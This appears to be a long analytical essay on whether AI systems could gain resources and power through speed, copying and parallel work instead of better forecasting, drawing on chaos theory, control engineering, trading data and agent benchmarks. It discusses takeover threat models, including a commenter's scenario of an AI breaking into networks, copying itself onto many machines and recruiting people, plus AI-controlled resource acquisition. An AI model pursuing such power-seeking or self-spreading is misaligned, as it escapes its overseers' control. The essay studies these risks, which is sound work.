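# Speed, copying and parallel labor as sources of AI advantage without better forecasts

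## The argument from limits to prediction, and the reply that AI does not need to predict better

Researchers who study AI risk disagree about how much power a very capable AI system could gain over people, partly because they disagree about prediction. Gaining power usually takes planning, planning depends on expectations about people and events, and nobody predicts the course of an economy or a war very well. Some writers conclude that greater intelligence would bring little advantage in long-range strategy, because beyond some limit in time it would no longer improve predictions. Some critics deny that human forecasters are near that limit. Others accept the limit but argue that AI could still gain money, access and influence, because software can work fast, cheaply and without rest, and anyone who has the files can copy it.

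Forecasting skill is how accurately an agent predicts events at a given lead time, which is the time between the forecast and the event. Skill at one lead time does not guarantee skill at another. For example, a meteorologist who is usually right about tomorrow's rain may do no better than an almanac at predicting rain on a day next month.

### Short-term work and long-term strategy

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued for such a limit in 2022, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They assume that AI will one day far outperform people in many fields, and that someone could build a system able to pursue a strategy over years. But they doubt that this system would have much advantage over people who use AI tools with narrower aims.

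The argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. A goal counts as short-term here if it yields a product that others can judge on its own merits, such as a program, a scientific paper or the design of a bridge. The bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Choosing the stocks that will earn the most over the next week also counts as short-term. Choosing a strategy to maximize a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out, and because the result depends on many other people. Short-term work therefore allows verification, a check that takes less effort than the work itself and distinguishes a successful attempt from a failed one.

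Barak and Edelman then claim that the returns to information-processing ability diminish as the forecasting horizon lengthens. Short-term forecasts are easy. Further out, uncertainty grows and a good forecast takes more data and ability, so a sophisticated forecaster beats a simple one by a wide margin. Further still, the system becomes unpredictable, and no one can do better than a simple baseline such as the historical average, which a modest forecaster can use as well as a brilliant one. They give weather and macroeconomics as examples, and they expect AI to have its largest advantage in the middle range. On this view, an AI engineer may well dominate a human engineer, while an AI chief executive would have little or no advantage over a human one.

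Barak and Edelman support this with Swedish data on men's scores in army entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6, although the executives earned roughly three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman infer that long-horizon jobs reward this kind of ability less. The inference is weak because, if running a company also takes charisma, firms will choose people who have some of both, and the average test score will fall even where more intelligence would always help. One of the two conceded in the comments on their post that this might be its weakest point.

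Barak and Edelman also expect training to favor short tasks. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for its actions, and it seldom reaches a reward that comes only at the end of a long sequence. If each step has a 1 percent chance of ending the attempt in failure, about 37 percent of attempts survive 100 steps and fewer than 1 percent survive 500. This makes strategy hard to learn by trial and error, but there are other ways to learn. A commenter under Barak and Edelman's post pointed out that language models, which learn by predicting the next word, still acquire a reasonable understanding of how the world develops over long periods.

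### Why better measurement buys so little time

Barak and Edelman call real-world systems "chaotic" but say in a footnote that they do not mean the full formal definition. Heninger and Johnson use the formal idea in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They start from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and for which nothing would be uncertain. They reply that nobody ever knows the present exactly, and that in some systems approximate knowledge of the present soon becomes useless for predicting the future.

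A chaotic system is one in which uncertainty grows exponentially with time. Suppose that the error in a forecast starts at size $\delta_0$ and doubles every $\tau$ days. After $t$ days it has grown to $\delta_0 \cdot 2^{t/\tau}$. Once it reaches some size $\Delta$, say the typical difference between two states of the system picked at random, the forecast is worthless. The forecast therefore lasts for

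$$T = \tau \log_2\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}\right)$$

days. Halving the initial error adds one doubling time to $T$, and halving it again adds only one more. This is what Heninger and Johnson mean when they write that reducing the initial uncertainty brings only logarithmic returns.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated that errors in the position and strength of storm systems double about every three days, according to Palmer (2024) in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. At that rate, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast by 30 days. Nine significant digits, which Heninger and Johnson give as the precision of the best measurement ever made, would allow forecasts of about 90 days. Errors grow much faster in some other systems. In pinball, Heninger (2023) calculated, an error the size of an atom grows to the size of the disks on the table within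 12 bounces.

For weather the formula is too generous, because storms contain clouds and clouds contain eddies, and errors at the smaller scales double faster. Palmer gives a worked example. Take a weather model that forecasts well for seven days, and halve the size of the boxes into which it divides the atmosphere. If errors at the newly resolved scale grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds half as much again. Continue forever and the total is

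$$7 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots\right) = 14 \text{ days}.$$

In a system of this kind, reducing the initial error cannot extend the prediction horizon beyond a finite limit unless the error is zero. When Palmer wrote, mathematicians had not settled whether the exact equations of fluid flow behave this way.

Researchers disagree about where the limit of prediction lies even for weather, the best-studied case. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) ran GraphCast, an AI weather model, on dates in 2020 for which the weather was already known. They repeatedly compared each forecast with the record and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent across 732 starting times. In 61 cases adjusted over a longer window, some skill lasted to at least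 33 days, more than twice the conventional two-week limit.

This proves less than it may seem to, because the method requires knowing the later weather in advance, and nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in real time. When Vonich and Hakim fed them into a different AI model, the largest error reduction was only 21 percent, so much of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. It is also unclear whether GraphCast is suitable for testing the limit. In *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig gave several AI weather models, including GraphCast, starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. None of the models reproduced the growth of these tiny differences in a physically consistent way, and some behaved as if the atmosphere were more predictable than it is. The two-week limit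 for a single forecast run is less certain than it was, but nobody has shown how to beat it in real time. Forecasters can already predict somewhat further ahead by averaging many runs, which cancels some of the random error. Vonich and Hakim cite skill up to about 23 days for such averages.

Chaotic systems can still have predictable statistics. Nobody can forecast the exact temperature in Paris on a given day next spring, but past records show its likely range. Heninger and Johnson add that even this kind of prediction can fail, because the statistics of some chaotic systems shift unpredictably. They think parts of the human brain behave chaotically, which would make some human behavior impossible to predict and so make people harder to manipulate precisely.

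This argument applies less directly to business or politics than the mathematics might suggest. A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), lists Heninger and Johnson's reservations about their own argument. Most systems people care about have very many variables, which makes them hard to prove chaotic. Engineers can sometimes design a system so that it isn't chaotic, or so that the chaos doesn't matter for its purpose. In some conditions they can also control which pattern of motion occurs.

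On the same page the two take up Barak and Edelman's essay and accept only part of it. They write that the benefit of each further increase in intelligence falls at long horizons, but that the ability needed for the best possible forecast need not, because finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system is itself difficult. They consider it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could hold their own against a superintelligent system. They think the essay's argument shows that the gap in skill may be smaller than one would expect, but not that it is close to zero. They therefore do not treat their own chaos argument as a guarantee of safety.

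### Whether people are already near the limit

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment under the post that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. The standard result, she wrote, concerns systems confined to a bounded set of states. Such a system settles into a fixed statistical pattern, after which knowing its starting point no longer helps predict its state. But wealth and technology have no ceiling at the scales that matter at present, and their growth has continued over long periods without giving way to random fluctuation. The system therefore will not erase the efforts of an agent that plans for growth.

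Barak replied that such a process can be split into a predictable trend, which a simple rule captures about as well as anything can, and a remainder that is noise over the long run. He argued that simple rules should eventually do better because complicated ones tend to be more sensitive to noise. Kosoy found this suspect without a more rigorous statement. She answered that processes run on many timescales at once, and that a planner can begin with the slow ones and work back to the fast ones.

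Barak's answer is a good one about forecasting, because extending the past trend in economic growth is hard to beat as a prediction. It is weaker against the point about accumulation. An investor needs a way to gain a larger share of a growing economy, but then keeps that share whether or not anyone forecast the growth well.

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, considers an earlier version of the limits argument, by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. Sotala agrees that the limits are real but sees no reason to think people are close to them. His main evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, whose members competed in a forecasting tournament. One question was whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a given date. Scores ran from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible,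 and random guessing scored 0.5. At the end of the first year, the best participants, called "superforecasters", scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

If practice and method can triple how far ahead people make useful forecasts, ordinary forecasters are some way below the limit of what is possible. Sotala thinks AI could go further. Human experts seem to handle about three causal factors when they imagine a scenario, and software need not have that limit. Teams of forecasters who pooled their information did better than individuals, and an AI system could pursue many lines of research at once and pool the results without the delays of reading and writing.

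All this evidence concerns forecasts made up to about a year ahead. In Tetlock's earlier study of long-term political and economic forecasts, highly educated experts did no better than newspaper readers, and Sotala quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who judge such forecasting impossible. Sotala replies that what counts as impossible depends on the tools. Weather forecasting, for example, was once mostly guesswork. That is a fair reason not to treat today's forecasting horizon as permanent, but it leaves open how far the horizon could move. Barak and Edelman could accept the tournament results, since they expect ability to help in the middle range of lead times that the tournaments covered.

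A further objection is that the argument from limits would apply equally to people, yet they plan in the same unpredictable world, some far more successfully than others. To show that AI could not do better, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities that exist, and nobody has shown this. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's post added that a small edge may be enough in a contest, since a rival who sees one step further can win the whole prize. These points do not establish that AI will forecast much better than people, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who says it cannot.

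### Gaining resources without better forecasts

The other reply leaves the question of limits open. A commenter under Barak and Edelman's post argued that if they are right that an AI system has no advantage in long-term planning over people with AI tools, the system will not make elaborate long-term plans: "It will make simple short-term plans where it has advantage". In the commenter's example, the AI breaks into computer networks, spreads its code across as many machines as possible, and finds people to build the technology it has designed.

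The example combines copying with engineering skill. Software can copy code onto thousands of machines even if its judgment is poor. Breaking into those machines takes superior engineering skill, and designing a new technology takes even more. A reader who doubts the example may accept the copying but doubt that AI would have the skill.

Another commenter argued, without relying on the engineering, that an agent that cannot foresee which plan will work has reason not to commit to any particular one. It can instead gather resources and power, which help with almost any aim, and decide later how to use them. This may take no more than ordinary human planning ability, and conceivably less. Gaining lasting control of money, computing power, property, access or influence is called resource acquisition.

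One of the two authors asked why an AI system would be more likely to succeed at this than a person with the same tools. The commenter agreed that a person might well succeed, and called that a problem of misuse. After this exchange, Barak and Edelman's position still holds, but only on the condition the author stated, that the AI is not significantly more capable than the people who oppose it. Their thought experiment of two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI staff and the other all AI, depends on the same condition.

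Barak and Edelman liken two of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence to properties of computers. "Speed superintelligence" corresponds to a processor's clock speed, and "collective superintelligence" to massive parallelism. They also argue that individual brilliance has not been the bottleneck for human achievement since language developed, because people combine their efforts. If so, the number of workers and the pace of their work may matter more than the foresight of any one of them, and AI could greatly change both.

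Structural advantages are those an AI system has because it is software, regardless of how good its judgment is. There are five, and they are easy to confuse with one another.

Speed is the number of rounds of observing, deciding and acting that a system completes in a given time. Low running cost means that another hour of its work costs less than an hour of comparable human work. Endurance is the ability to keep working without sleep, boredom or fatigue. Copying lets an operator add workers without training each one afresh, and each running copy is called an instance. Parallel work means that many instances act at the same time, on separate jobs, on separate attempts at one job, or on different parts of it. A system that can be copied many times may still gain little from parallel work.

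The resources an agent gains, $R(F, S)$, depend on its forecasting skill $F$ and the amount $S$ of some structural advantage, such as speed or number of copies. The advantage substitutes for skill wherever increasing $S$ can keep $R$ constant as $F$ falls. This may not be possible at every level of $F$. An agent with no idea which markets exist, for example, may gain nothing however many copies it runs. Each further loss of skill can also require a larger increase in $S$ to offset.

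A structural advantage substitutes for forecasting skill in this sense only when the agent gets the result without a better forecast. When Sotala imagines an AI system that researches many aspects of a question at once, the parallel work instead raises forecasting skill.

Speed could reduce how far ahead an agent needs to predict. An agent that can correct its course every minute has less need to know where it will be in a month. AI Impacts notes that one can control even a chaotic system if the corrections come faster than its errors grow, and a reader of *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that good players avoid situations they would have to predict. Instead of forecasting which attempt will succeed, an agent working in parallel could make all the attempts and keep the one that works, provided it can tell which one that is. Copying provides enough instances to make the attempts,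 and low running costs make the failures affordable. Endurance could remove the need to forecast when an opportunity will arise, because the system can watch all the time.

These descriptions show what substitution would look like if it happened. They assume that corrections are possible, failures are survivable, and someone can recognize success. Rivals may also have the same software. The first question is how much forecasting skill each structural advantage can replace, and under what conditions, when the system's judgment is no better than a person's. The second is whether the labor it supplies turns into resources controlled by the AI system rather than its owner.

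## How fast correction takes the place of long-range forecasts

Speed has a more developed theory behind it than the other structural advantages. Much of that theory comes from control engineering, and an argument about pinball produced one of its clearest statements in the debate about AI.

### Prediction and control in pinball

Heninger's pinball calculation describes a simplified table. Three disks with a radius of 2 centimeters stand in a triangle, 5 centimeters apart, on a flat board without friction. A ball that strikes a disk slightly off its expected line meets the curved surface at a slightly different angle, and the deviation widens on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least $2L/R$, where $L$ is the distance between the disks and $R$ is their radius. Here that factor is 5, which is where the limit of 12 bounces comes from. By then an atom-sized error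 has grown to

$$10^{-10} \times 5^{12} \approx 0.024 \text{ meters},$$

which is more than the radius of a disk. Nobody can place a ball with better than atomic precision, so no intelligence can predict its path any further. Heninger inferred that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that works consistently, and that chaos therefore puts a ceiling on skill.

He also described how professionals avoid the problem. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it, and keep it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI and statistics, replied that this concession refutes the conclusion. By his account, experts can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired. The calculation describes a game in which nobody acts after the launch. A player with flippers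 has to predict the ball's path only from the flipper to the ramp and back, and each catch removes the accumulated error.

Heninger is right that there is a limit to predicting the free ball, and Branwen is right that this does not limit the score. But the professionals' method depends on the table having a predictable, high-scoring region within reach of the flippers. In Heninger's version, where the aim is to keep the ball bouncing among the disks, the limit on prediction does limit how well anyone can do without touching the ball. Some readers suggested guiding it by hand or with an electromagnet. The rules of pinball forbid this, but outside games people can often change a situation they cannot predict. Another reader replied that even then, the precision of the sensors and motors would limit how much intelligence could add.

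Branwen argued more broadly that speed of control, quality of prediction and power of intervention can substitute for one another, so a controller that acts very quickly can manage with poor predictions and weak interventions. One of his examples is the tokamak, a type of fusion reactor whose hot plasma would disperse within milliseconds if left alone. The systems that hold the plasma in place are very fast but not especially clever. Another is a robot hand that wins at rock-paper-scissors. It doesn't need to model its opponent's thinking, because a high-speed camera detects the shape of the other hand in time for the robot to respond.

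### How much accuracy a correction saves

Engineers use the term feedback control for steering by observing the result of each action and correcting any error, instead of predicting the whole path in advance. A small calculation shows how much this can reduce the need for accurate forecasts.

Suppose that the error in a plan doubles every day, and that the plan fails once the error passes some tolerance. To run for 30 days without correction, the plan must start with an error no larger than $1/2^{30}$ of the tolerance, or about a billionth. An agent that corrects the plan every day only has to bring the error back to half the tolerance each time, because the error will double before the next correction. More generally, if the error doubles every $d$ days and the agent corrects it every $h$ days, each correction may leave an error of up to

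$$2^{-h/d}$$

times the tolerance.

Most of the reduction in required accuracy comes before the interval between corrections is as short as the doubling time. Going from monthly to daily corrections lets the agent be about 500 million times less accurate. Hourly corrections then raise the permitted error only from 50 to 97 percent of the tolerance, and faster correction cannot raise it above 100 percent. The value of speed therefore depends on how fast the situation changes, and being able to revise a plan every minute is of little use if the plan takes months to go wrong.

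Frequent corrections can also be gentler. Suppose an error of $\varepsilon$ remains after each correction and doubles in a day if left alone. An agent that corrects daily has to remove a full $\varepsilon$ at once. With hourly corrections, the error grows by only about 3 percent between corrections, so each push removes about $0.03\varepsilon$. If the effort of a push rises with the square of its size, 24 small pushes take about a fiftieth as much effort as the single large one. If every push takes the same effort regardless of size, they take 24 times as much.

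Fast correction works only if the agent can measure the error, act strongly enough to reduce it, and predict which way its action will move things over the next interval. If that prediction is wrong, acting faster only produces more mistakes per hour. Correction replaces skill at long-range forecasting, but the agent still needs some ability to forecast over short periods.

### A model of forecasting with costly adjustment

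Unlike in that example, the target usually moves, and changing course has drawbacks. In *Prediction*, the economists Millner and Heyen (2021) asked how much long-range accuracy helps someone who can keep adjusting. Their 2018 draft gives the full derivation.

Each period has a best possible choice $\theta$, which the decision-maker does not know in advance. It might be the output at which a firm earns the most, given a price that keeps changing. She begins with the choice $X$ that she made last time and moves to a new one, $X'$. Her loss for the period is

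$$\tfrac{1}{2}(X' - \theta)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(X' - X)^2.$$

The first term is the loss from being wrong. The second is the adjustment cost, the loss from changing course, and $\alpha$ sets its size. Because this term is squared, one move of 10 units adds ten times as much loss as ten moves of one unit combined, which gives her a reason to look ahead and start moving early. She also cares somewhat less about later losses, multiplying each period's loss by a discount factor $\beta$ for every period of delay.

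At the end of each period she receives a new forecast for every future period. Its accuracy depends only on the lead time. A forecast made five periods ahead may be poor, but next period she will get a four-period forecast of the same event, then a three-period one, and she combines each with what she already believed. Her best policy turns out to be simple:

$$X' = aX + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} b_t \mu_t, \qquad b_t = \frac{a}{\alpha}(a\beta)^t.$$

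Here $\mu_t$ is her current estimate of the best choice $t$ periods from now, and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1, the smaller of the two solutions of

$$\alpha\beta\,a^2 - (1+\alpha+\alpha\beta)\,a + \alpha = 0.$$

The weights sum to 1, so the new choice is an average of where she already is and where she expects she ought to be, now and later. If adjustment carries no penalty, all the weight goes on the present period and she can ignore later ones. As $\alpha$ rises, she moves less and looks further ahead. Each additional period ahead gets $a\beta$ times the weight of the one before. With $\beta = 0.95$, that ratio is about 0.37 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.55 at $\alpha = 3$. At $\alpha = 3$ she is so reluctant to move that her choices follow only about a tenth of the variation in $\theta$.

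| Share of the weight, with $\beta = 0.95$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Previous choice | 38.7% | 57.6% |
| Best choice this period | 38.7% | 19.2% |
| One period ahead | 14.2% | 10.5% |
| Two periods ahead | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| Three to nine periods ahead | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| Ten or more periods ahead | under 0.01% | 0.1% |

These weights show how much her expectations matter, but not exactly how much she would gain from improving them. To measure that gain, Millner and Heyen gave the decision-maker a fixed total amount of predictive accuracy and calculated how she would divide it among lead times. She assigns most of it to forecasts one to four steps ahead. Even when adjustment is very costly, she assigns very little to forecasts more than ten steps ahead. These results held whether her initial uncertainty grew quickly or slowly with lead time. The fixed total is only a device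 for comparing benefits, since accuracy is unlikely to be equally hard to improve at every lead time in reality.

Long-range forecasts have real advantages in the model. They cover the periods the decision-maker knows least about, and an early warning improves every decision she makes until the event arrives. When Millner and Heyen valued a small improvement at each lead time separately, long-range improvements were often worth more. If uncertainty grew fast enough with distance, the value of an improvement rose without limit as the lead time increased. The ranking reversed once they let the forecasts interact, because the decision-maker gets another forecast as the event approaches, and an accurate short-range forecast can then correct the errors of the long-range one.

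Millner and Heyen measure time in forecast updates, so ten steps could mean ten days for weather or ten quarters for inflation. Their result therefore doesn't give a fixed number of months beyond which foresight stops mattering.

Millner and Heyen also state two limits of the model. First, losses depend only on the distance from the best choice, so an error of a given size causes the same loss in either direction and in every state of the world. This leaves out a firm that merely wastes money if it produces too much but goes bankrupt if it produces too little. Second, the decision-maker's actions don't affect how the environment changes. Millner and Heyen think this fits individuals, firms and small countries, but not an actor large enough to alter the uncertainties it faces. An AI system that was just beginning to acquire resources might fit the model reasonably well, but the model would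 not fit one that already had a lot of influence or one whose rivals changed their plans in response to its own.

The model also assumes that adjustment is always possible. The American Economic Association's summary of the work, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), gives the example of a farmer who chooses a crop at the start of the season and cannot change it two months later. The farmer needs a forecast that far ahead, and so does anyone else who faces an irreversible choice.

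### Why fast thinking is not enough

A correction takes effect only after the agent has observed, decided and acted, and the error keeps growing in the meantime. Suppose again that the error doubles daily, that deciding takes one day and that acting takes five. Each correction must then leave an error below 1/64 of the tolerance. If the agent could decide instantly, acting would still take five days, so the error left would have to be below 1/32 of the tolerance. Eliminating decision time therefore only doubles the error that a correction can leave.

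Adjustment costs can have the same effect, and Millner and Heyen's rule gives its size. Suppose an agent decides once a day with $\alpha = 1$, and ignore discounting. Each further day ahead gets 0.38 of the weight of the day before. Now suppose the agent decides every hour, but the change itself, such as refitting a factory, is still as expensive to hurry. Making a given change in one hour costs 24 times as much as spreading it evenly over a day, while an hour in the wrong position loses only a twenty-fourth as much as a day. For hourly decisions, $\alpha$ is therefore $24 \times 24 = 576$. Each further hour ahead then gets 0.96 of the weight of the hour before, which compounds to 0.37 over 24 hours, so the agent still has to look about as many days ahead even though it decides 24 times as often.

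If action also becomes cheaper, so that $\alpha$ is 1 for an hourly decision, the horizon shrinks to a few hours. Editing software, sending messages and trading shares come close to this. Hiring people and putting up buildings do not, so a fast thinker needs nearly as much foresight there as a slow one.

### What speed alone earns in financial markets

High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, is close to a test of speed alone. Some of it is latency arbitrage. If the price of an American stock-index future jumps in Chicago, offers to trade related shares elsewhere become out of date, and traders race to accept them before their owners can cancel. The traders all see the same public signal and know what it means, so the fastest one wins.

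Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, identified the losers of such races from the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the exchange's replies to failed requests. Ordinary market data omit the losers because an order that arrives too late leaves no trace in the list of available offers. The study used about 2.2 billion messages covering 43 trading days in 2015 and the 350 largest companies listed on the exchange. It counted an episode as a race if at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side, almost simultaneously, and at least one succeeded while another failed. It measured the winner's gain by comparing the price in the race with the market price shortly afterwards.

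The typical share among the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22 percent of trading volume in these shares, but the average race was worth only about £2. Extrapolating from London, Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races were worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending mainly on how they defined a race.

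Traders earn very little of this money through foresight. About 80 percent of races at least broke even one second later, whereas the chief executive of one high-frequency trading firm had said that 51 or 52 percent of its trades made a profit. In these races, speed replaces nearly all the forecasting that other trading requires. This is good evidence that the substitution occurs and can be profitable.

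There is also evidence that the profit from speed is limited. The value of a race depends on the gap between the old price and the new one, so a trader who wins by a full second earns no more from it than one who wins by a few microseconds. A faster trader can win a larger share of the profits but cannot make prices jump more often. Across the days in the sample, trading volume alone explained about 81 percent of the variation in total race profits, which came to about £42,000 for every £1 billion traded. The $5 billion figure is before firms pay for microwave links, specialized chips and premises next to exchanges, but it excludes currencies, bonds, futures and options, and any profit from speed outside these races.

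Six firms won 82 percent of the races but also accounted for 87 percent of the losses, since they mostly raced one another. Speed is therefore worth little unless rivals are slower. The same would apply to AI systems if several organizations ran systems of similar speed.

The gain also depends on the rule that exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival, so even a tiny lead decides who gets the trade. An exchange could instead collect the orders that arrive within a short interval and process them together, which economists call a frequent batch auction. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races through market designs like this would lower investors' cost of trading by 17 percent. A regulator could thus take away most of this income without building anything faster, though the firms that profit have good reason to oppose the change.

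### Whether speed matters outside a few special tasks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas. They accept that it is a real limitation and that it helps explain why machines dominate chess, but they say most areas require neither long high-speed calculations nor fast reactions. When a task does demand superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole system.

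Trading mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The programs that win races to trade first have a narrow job, and people decide which markets the firm enters and how much it risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also explain well why fast computation so often doesn't produce fast progress in the world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but over more than two decades, because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last.

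One weakness of the argument is that fast reactions are only one benefit of speed. An analyst who finishes a week's work in an afternoon can revise it several times before the deadline, even if the job doesn't require quick reflexes. Much ordinary office work benefits from speed in this way.

People also cannot always separate the fast parts from the overall control. The arrangement works if they can step in before the automatic part has done more damage than they can accept, the same condition as in the doubling example. When it fails, the usual remedy is to slow the machines down. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Afterwards, new curbs such as circuit breakers halted trading when prices moved too far. They rely on monitoring, audits and automatic stops rather than having a person approve every decision by an AI system.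 In most cases, they write, that person would end up approving decisions without really checking them, or a less safe competitor would win. Their measures may well suffice in a regulated market, but they offer less protection in a conflict, such as an attack on a computer network, where the other side does not have to obey the stop and the quick decisions may also be the important ones.

### How fast current models work

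AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, now finish many computer tasks faster than people do. METR, which tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that agents are "several times" faster on tasks they complete successfully. It gives no exact figure because the time depends heavily on the company running the model and on the software around it. METR's tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

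*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with people in several occupations. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3 percent less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast, and used 96.4 percent fewer actions. On average, each agent action therefore took more than three times as long as a person's.

That matters for feedback control, which depends on how many rounds of observing and acting fit into an hour. In this comparison, the agents finished sooner because they needed fewer rounds, even though each round took them longer than it took people. One agent action may do more than one human action, since an agent can write a whole program where a person makes a series of clicks. METR similarly explains its own results by noting that agents often write code in one go and need to look up less. Needing fewer rounds is an advantage in getting work done, but stabilizing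 a plasma requires fast rounds.

Other figures measure how much time agents save their users. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 in which seven METR technical staff worked with Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. METR compared these estimates with the time the staff spent and found a savings factor of about 1.5 to 13. Nobody did the tasks by hand to check the estimates, and the analysis covers only tasks for which the staff chose to use the agent.

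The time people spend checking AI output can cancel the gain from working faster. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*, the comparison of agents and workers also found that automation can slow people's work by 17.7 percent once verification time is included. In that case the slow step is a person reading the output, and a faster model would not shorten it.

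The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) timed models in June 2026 on long office tasks, such as building a financial model or a board presentation. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting took about 11 minutes per task, and Claude Opus 4.8 took about 23. The firm estimated 28.5 minutes for Claude Fable 5, based on an output of about 139,000 tokens (word fragments) at 91 tokens per second. Running tools took only about 12 percent of the time on average. Most of the delay came from the model, so faster models will shorten such tasks almost in proportion.

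At 91 tokens per second, a language model takes 11 milliseconds to produce one token. More than a thousand of the shortest trading races could run one after another in that time. The model therefore has no speed advantage in the market where speed pays most directly. It could write a fast trading program, but trading firms already have programs that compete over microseconds.

Models are getting faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the new model, together with changes to the software it uses to operate a computer, completes tasks on a web-browsing test 1.9 times as fast as its predecessor. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that customers can also pay Anthropic double the normal price to run Claude Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed. A speedup of that size would cut the 28.5-minute task in the Fable 5 estimate to about 13 minutes,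 because the three minutes spent on tools would stay the same. Rivals can buy the same setting at the same price, so it gives an AI system an advantage over people working unaided but not over people who use the same model.

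## How much labor copying supplies, at what price and how reliably

A faster setting gets more work out of each instance of a model. Copying adds instances, as many as the available chips can run.

### From one trained model to many workers

Training a language model is expensive and produces a large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. Afterwards, any suitable machine that holds the file can run the model, and the thousandth instance starts with the same skills as the first. A firm with a model that can keep accounts can run a thousand copies if it has enough chips, without having to find a thousand accountants who each spent years learning the work.

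Copying a model's weights doesn't spread what an instance learns on the job. If one instance spends a week working out how a customer keeps its records, that knowledge is in its notes and in the text it is processing, and the other instances lack it until someone passes it on. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that millions of instances could share what they learn and so accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. But that advantage would come from the instances becoming more skilled, so it doesn't show that copying can make up for a lack of skill.

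To estimate how many workers a stock of chips provides, start with its running capacity $C$, such as the number of tokens it can produce in an hour. Divide by the amount $u$ that one instance uses, and then make two corrections:

$$W = \frac{C}{u} \times \frac{168}{40} \times q$$

The fraction 168/40, or 4.2, corrects for hours, because software can run all 168 hours of the week while a full-time employee works about 40. The factor $q$ corrects for pace and quality, and is the useful work an instance does in an hour divided by the useful work a person does in an hour. The result, $W$, is the number of human-equivalent workers, meaning how many full-time people would do the same amount of work in the same period on tasks the AI can do. A larger $W$ does not help with tasks the model cannot do.

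### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, bases an argument on such a count in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. Earlier writers had mostly worried about systems far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky instead assumes AI with roughly human abilities and argues that it could still be dangerous, because it could come to outnumber people and control more resources than they do. The argument therefore doesn't require any single AI system to forecast better than a person.

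Karnofsky's example relies on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates the cost of training and running an AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Suppose that a developer creates one around 2036, and that training it takes vastly more computation than running it, much as Microsoft spent far more on developing Windows than anyone spends on running it on one computer. If the developer then uses as much computing power to run the system as it used to train it, it can run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky regards this as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research ways to use it more efficiently.

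The number of copies depends almost entirely on how much computation training takes compared with running one copy. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the computation used for training could run 300 million copies for a year only if it were about $10^{16}$ times what one copy uses in a second. If a copy turned out to need a thousand times more computation to work at a human level, the same amount would run only 300,000 copies for a year.

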